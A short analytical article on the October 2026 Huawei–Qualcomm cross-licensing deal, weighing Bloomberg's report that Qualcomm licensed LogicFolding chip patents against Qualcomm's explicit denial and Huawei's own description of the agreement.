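On 5 October, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported that Qualcomm had agreed to license patents behind LogicFolding, and called the agreement a win for Huawei that helps validate its chipmaking. If Qualcomm, a leading American chip designer, had sought out those patents, that would have been good evidence that LogicFolding interests companies with access to TSMC.

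The two companies did sign a patent deal, which Huawei (2026) announced that day as a broad, multi-year agreement that lets each company use patents held by the other. It covers 5G, computing, AI and networking, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026). Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents in computing, AI, networking and other fields. The transaction still needs regulatory approval.

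The next day, a Qualcomm spokesperson said it was inaccurate to link the agreement to LogicFolding, and rejected reports that Qualcomm would pay Huawei more for licences than it received. The analyst Max Weinbach obtained the statement, and IT之家 published it in Chinese. Qualcomm gave the same answers directly to National Business Daily and to Yicai's Chinese-language site. Downing still repeated Bloomberg's claim in a headline on 7 October, attributing it to a report.

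Huawei has emphasised other technology. Yicai's Chinese-language site reported that Alan Fan, Huawei's head of intellectual property, pointed to the company's contributions to the 4G and 5G standards. Bloomberg cites a Huawei spokesperson as saying the cross-licence spans 5G devices, AI services, networks, and near- and co-packaged optics. Near-packaged optics is the technology behind Hi-ONE, so the deal may cover part of what Huawei includes in the Tau Scaling Law even if it does not involve folding.

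A broad licence could include stacking patents that neither side specifically asked for, which might explain the conflicting accounts. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't check. But Qualcomm's denial is explicit, and the deal shouldn't count as an endorsement of LogicFolding. Even a confirmed licence wouldn't mean Qualcomm planned to fold its chips, because companies with large patent portfolios often sign such agreements to avoid suing each other.
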